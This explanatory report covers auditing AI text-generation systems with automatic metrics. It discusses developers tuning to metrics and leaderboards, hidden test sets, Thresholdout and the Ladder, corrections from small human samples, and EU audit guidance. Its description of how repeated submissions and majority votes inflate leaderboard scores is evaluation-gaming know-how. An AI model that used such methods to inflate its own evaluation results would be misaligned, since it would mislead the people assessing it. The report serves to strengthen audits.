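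In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used GEMBA, a language model judge, to estimate the difference in quality between pairs of translation systems, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the difference that human raters had found.

It is hard to tell from the outputs alone whether anyone fitted the system to the metrics. A developer may have used a metric to choose outputs, sampling settings or training data. A company that builds on someone else's model may not even know which reward models were used to train it.

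Developers can also fit their models to a metric based on human votes. *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* (Reiter) summarises research by Singh and colleagues (2025) on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of model answers. Large developers submitted many variants of a model and published only the best result. They also got more of the site's data to train on, which could double a model's score there. The variant with the published result was not necessarily the one customers could use.

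Decoding settings can have a large effect on quality. In the min-p experiments, Mistral 7B lost nearly all its accuracy on school maths problems when only the temperature was raised. Some important settings, such as numerical precision, are easy to overlook. The number of candidates per prompt and the metric that picks among them are also settings. The premise that the public service uses the audited settings is the easiest of the three to test, because an auditor can send it the same prompts and compare the scores, but the developer can change the settings soon after the test.

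### Fixed or hidden scoring sets

The main argument for a fixed, public set of metrics is that scores stay comparable over time. When Perspective API's developer retrained it, new scores were no longer comparable with old ones, so a language model could appear safer without having changed. Other researchers can also repeat an audit that uses public metrics. Developers know in advance what the auditor will measure, which seems only fair if a bad score has legal or commercial consequences.

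The drawback of fixed metrics is that developers can specialise in them. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. An evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer builds whatever model will score best, and the evaluator then runs the test. A "task" is any instrument that scores a model, so it can be a metric. They prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves out some that matter, no scoring rule can guarantee the best outcome for society. For any rule, there is some combination of omitted tasks and priorities under which the developer's best choice is not society's.

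Suppose accuracy, fluency and dialect coverage matter equally to users, but the auditor has metrics only for accuracy and fluency. The developer divides a fixed amount of effort among the three, and quality in each is the square root of its share of the effort.

| Scoring set | Accuracy | Fluency | Dialects | Audit score | Average quality for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
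| Hidden; developer expects any of the three | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Hiding the scoring set improves the system for users even though the auditor still can't measure dialects, because the developer only has to believe that a dialect test is possible. The audit score also falls, so an auditor who compared scores before and after the change would wrongly conclude that the system had got worse.

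This depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator scores a single randomly drawn task, the loss to society is at most

4 × (range of scores) × (distance between the developer's beliefs and society's priorities)

The distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If scores run from 0 to 1, no loss can exceed 1, so the bound becomes uninformative once the distance reaches 0.25. A developer confident that nobody will test dialects will ignore them whether the scoring set is public or hidden.

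#### What each round of testing gives away

Repeated use also gradually reveals a hidden set of tasks. If the evaluator reveals k tasks from N possible tasks in each of t rounds, Truong and colleagues' bound on the loss grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N). With 400 possible tasks, the bound reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds of 4 tasks and 44% after ten rounds of 32. Using fewer tasks per round reveals less but makes the score noisier, with almost three times as much random error for 4 tasks as for 32.

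Drawing new tasks from the same pool doesn't solve this, because the developer learns what the pool contains. The evaluator also has to add the kinds of task it has been missing, which it might find through user complaints or reviews of its coverage. Truong and colleagues simulated this with skills estimated from 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The evaluator started with tasks for only four of the eight skills. When it didn't add missing kinds of task, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When it did add them, the loss peaked and then declined.

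The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues think is the default for many benchmarks. They model the developer as a formula, but a real developer may respond more slowly or have wrong beliefs. Updating is also slow in practice, and they report that HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. They acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to check, so the public has to trust the evaluator.

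It matters whether an auditor of generated text hides the prompts or the metrics. LiveBench, for example, replaces its questions every month. This makes the answers hard to memorise, but it would not stop a developer from fitting a system to a fixed judge.

An auditor could keep a small public set of metrics for comparisons over time and add hidden metrics that change from year to year. If scores on the public metrics keep rising while new metrics show little difference between the old and new versions of the system, fitting to the public metrics is a likely explanation. Scoring both versions with the same new metrics avoids comparing metrics of different difficulty.

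### How repeated feedback wears out a hidden test

Even with a perfect metric, a hidden test set becomes less reliable if developers can keep consulting it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, and held out half of the records as a test set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then predicted the label by a vote of the 500 strongest. No method can predict a random label more than 50% of the time, but the analyst's measured accuracy on the test set was over 63%.

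The test set was misleading because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes. A developer who submits one setting after another to a hidden test and keeps those that raise the score does much the same thing, even without seeing the test items or intending to cheat.

#### Returning less information

Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout. Applied to an audit, it would work like this:

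1. The developer measures a system's average score on public prompts.
2. The auditor computes the same average on hidden prompts and compares the two, with a little random noise added to the comparison.
3. If they are close, the auditor returns the public average, so the developer learns only that the two agree.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, the auditor returns the hidden average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the auditor stops answering.

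The number of questions the auditor can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as few of those questions reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard gives a team a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This prevents the team from learning from small random changes.

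Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder, their rule for releasing leaderboard scores, against a deliberate attack on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. By a normal approximation, 1,000 random submissions would give the majority vote a score of about 61% on an ordinary leaderboard, although it would do no better than chance on other items. This inflation grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, the guaranteed limit on the error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the limit by about a quarter.

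The Ladder assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the amount of test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. An auditor would face the same problem if a developer submitted systems under several names.

Reusing test data does not always inflate scores. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a contest to predict photo quality. The leading teams' scores on the public leaderboard were, if anything, slightly worse than their scores on data they had never had feedback on, and the differences were within normal random variation. A yearly audit that returns one number reveals far less about its test data than a leaderboard that anyone can query all day.

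Thresholdout and the Ladder do not correct metric bias, so if a metric inflates scores, they will estimate the inflated score very accurately.

### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

An auditor can measure metric bias directly by having people rate some of the audited system's outputs. Suppose a metric averages 0.90 on 10,000 unrated outputs. People rate another 200, chosen at random, and give them an average of 0.78, while the metric gives the same 200 an average of 0.91. The metric is therefore 0.13 too high on the rated outputs, and the auditor subtracts this from the large average:

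estimate = 0.90 + (0.78 − 0.91) = 0.77

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The result is slightly below the human average of 0.78 because the 200 rated outputs scored a little higher on the metric than the rest.

#### Attaching an interval

The uncertainty has two sources, the correction and the large average:

variance = Var(human − metric) / (rated outputs) + Var(metric) / (unrated outputs)

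Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the metric scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.20. The variance of the estimate is 0.04/200 + 0.0225/10,000 = 0.000202, so its standard error is 0.0142. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

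| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metric only, 10,000 outputs | 0.90 | 0.897 to 0.903 |
| People only, 200 outputs | 0.78 | 0.745 to 0.815 |
| Combined | 0.77 | 0.742 to 0.798 |

The metric-only interval is by far the narrowest, but it is far from the human ratings. With human ratings alone, the auditor would need about 309 ratings instead of 200 to get an interval as narrow as the combined one. Adding the metric therefore reduces the number of ratings needed by 35%.

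The general version multiplies every metric score by a constant λ:

estimate = λ · (metric average on unrated outputs) + average of (human − λ · metric) on rated outputs

The best λ is close to the covariance of the human and metric scores divided by the variance of the metric scores. In this example, that ratio is 1. If the metric is unrelated to the human scores, the best λ is zero and the estimate is the average of the human scores. With the best λ and many unrated outputs, the share of human ratings saved is approximately the squared correlation between the two scores, which is 0.36 here.

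The correction removes any constant bias in the metric. The estimate remains valid even if the developer fitted the system to the metric, because the ratings are of the fitted system's own outputs. Unlike MINTADJUST, this method can remove errors that all the metrics share.

However, fitting makes the metric less useful. In the earlier model of selection, the correlation between metric and quality was 0.71 overall but about 0.30 among the top-scoring 1% of texts. A metric that could halve the number of ratings needed on ordinary texts would reduce it by only about 9% on these. The auditor also needs new ratings whenever the developer changes the system, because the metric may overrate the new version by a different amount.

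#### Which metrics save the most

Gao, Sicilia and Shi applied this method to comparisons between translation systems. For each pair of systems, they computed the squared correlation between the human and metric score differences on the same source texts, then averaged over all pairs. The result is approximately the share of human ratings that a metric saves. They tested it on six datasets from WMT competitions, and these are the results for four of them:

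| Dataset | Best metric | Ratings saved | Ratings saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English–German | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| 2022, English–Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| 2022, Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| 2023, English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |

WMT decided to have people rate every system in 2026. On this evidence, using metrics could have reduced the number of ratings only slightly without widening the intervals.

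A metric can rank whole systems well and still save very few human ratings, because to save ratings it has to predict on which texts one system does better than the other. For English-to-Russian translation, chrF's average scores for systems had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average scores, but chrF would have saved only 2% of the ratings.

The corrected intervals were reliable, though. With GEMBA, the share containing the true difference rose from about 30% to close to the intended 95%.

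Very small samples are riskier. In simulations with 20 ratings, the standard test wrongly found a difference between equally good systems up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly flips the direction of each difference and recomputes the result, stayed close to 5%. Having people rate the two systems on different inputs, rather than the same ones, more than doubled the average variance in all three 2022 datasets.

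#### What 200 ratings cannot show

The method treats human ratings as correct. If raters prefer fluent mistranslations, as they might if they can't read the source, the corrected score will favor those mistranslations too.

An average can also hide rare failures. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. Finding no dangerous outputs among 200 rules out only rates above roughly 1.5%, with 95% confidence. An auditor who cares about rare failures has to search for them separately.

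### Practical checks

Many auditors will have few human ratings or none. Some cheaper checks can still show where the inference from score to quality is weak.

**Disclosure of tuning metrics.** The auditor can ask which metrics the developer used to choose outputs, settings and training data, and give those metrics less weight. This takes almost no effort, but it depends on complete answers, and several teams in the 2025 translation competition did not name the metrics in their summaries. The auditor also can't tell from disclosure how much of a score is metric bias, so it is more useful for choosing metrics than for correcting scores.

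A second metric has to work differently from the tuning metric, or it may miss the same errors. XCOMET-XXL, for example, gave a perfect score to MetricX's mistranslation. Before relying on a second metric, an auditor could test both on outputs with known faults, such as wrong numbers or missing sentences, and check that they don't miss the same ones.

If a tuned system improves on one metric and gets worse on another, the disagreement needs investigating, but it doesn't show which metric is right. In 2021, for example, BLEU fell when MBR decoding improved German translations. Agreement between metrics doesn't show that quality improved either, since every neural metric kept rising while Icelandic translations filled up with foreign words.

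An auditor who has people rate disproportionately many of the outputs on which metrics disagree has to weight the ratings by each group's share of all outputs. Suppose metrics disagree on 10% of outputs, and people rate 100 of these and 100 of the others. If the target metric is 0.40 too high on the disputed outputs and 0.10 too high on the rest, its average score should be lowered by 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.13. Averaging all 200 ratings without weights would lower it by 0.25 and make the system look much worse than it is.

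**Results by group.** An overall average can improve while the system gets worse for speakers of one dialect. Scoring each dialect separately can reveal this, but only if the metric works for that dialect and the sample is large enough. If a group accounts for 5% of outputs, a random sample of 200 contains about ten from that group. With the standard deviations above, the margin of error for the group is about ±0.12, compared with ±0.03 overall. The auditor therefore has to sample extra outputs from small groups.

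Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, describe AuditKIT, evaluation software that computes a short code from the model, data, metrics and run settings, so changing any of these changes the code. They warn that two runs with the same code can still give different results, and that comparing runs requires matching prompts, decoding settings, judge settings and metric versions.

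A log describes the system the auditor tested, which may differ from the one users get. It should therefore be detailed enough for someone to repeat the test on the deployed system. It should include the number of candidate outputs, the metric used to choose among them and the numerical precision.

The log should also record how many outputs the auditor failed to score. AuditKIT counts these separately instead of scoring them as zero. If a judge returns an unreadable verdict for 10% of outputs and the auditor scores those outputs as zero, a true average of 0.90 becomes 0.81.

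### What EU guidance asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models is a voluntary framework under Article 56 of the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Developers can follow it to show that they meet their legal obligations. The part most relevant to audits is the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers models with "systemic risk". A report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, lists the Code's categories of such risk as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

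In the chapter, signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. They also recognise that model evaluations are integral throughout a model's lifecycle, and that they need to keep assessing whether their safeguards work.

An appendix covers how evaluators should run the model. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating what the model can do. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects people to use it. Examples include adjusting the computation used per answer, rate limits, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

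The requirement to match the expected context directly affects whether an auditor tests the settings that users get. If a developer expects customers to generate 100 answers and keep the best, testing one answer at a time would not match that use. But the examples do not specify a metric or temperature, and the aim is to find dangerous abilities. The settings that bring out the most dangerous behaviour may differ from those most users get, so an auditor who wants to know about both has to run two tests.

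The chapter applies to providers of models, not to providers of AI systems. It therefore does not cover a company that only builds a translation app on another company's model, even if that company sets its own temperature and uses its own metric to choose outputs.

The Joint Research Centre recommends evaluating models in tiers and reserving the more rigorous and costly safety tests for only some of them. This would save money, but it has the same weakness as WMT's use of AutoRank in 2025, because results on cheap tests determine which models get the expensive ones.
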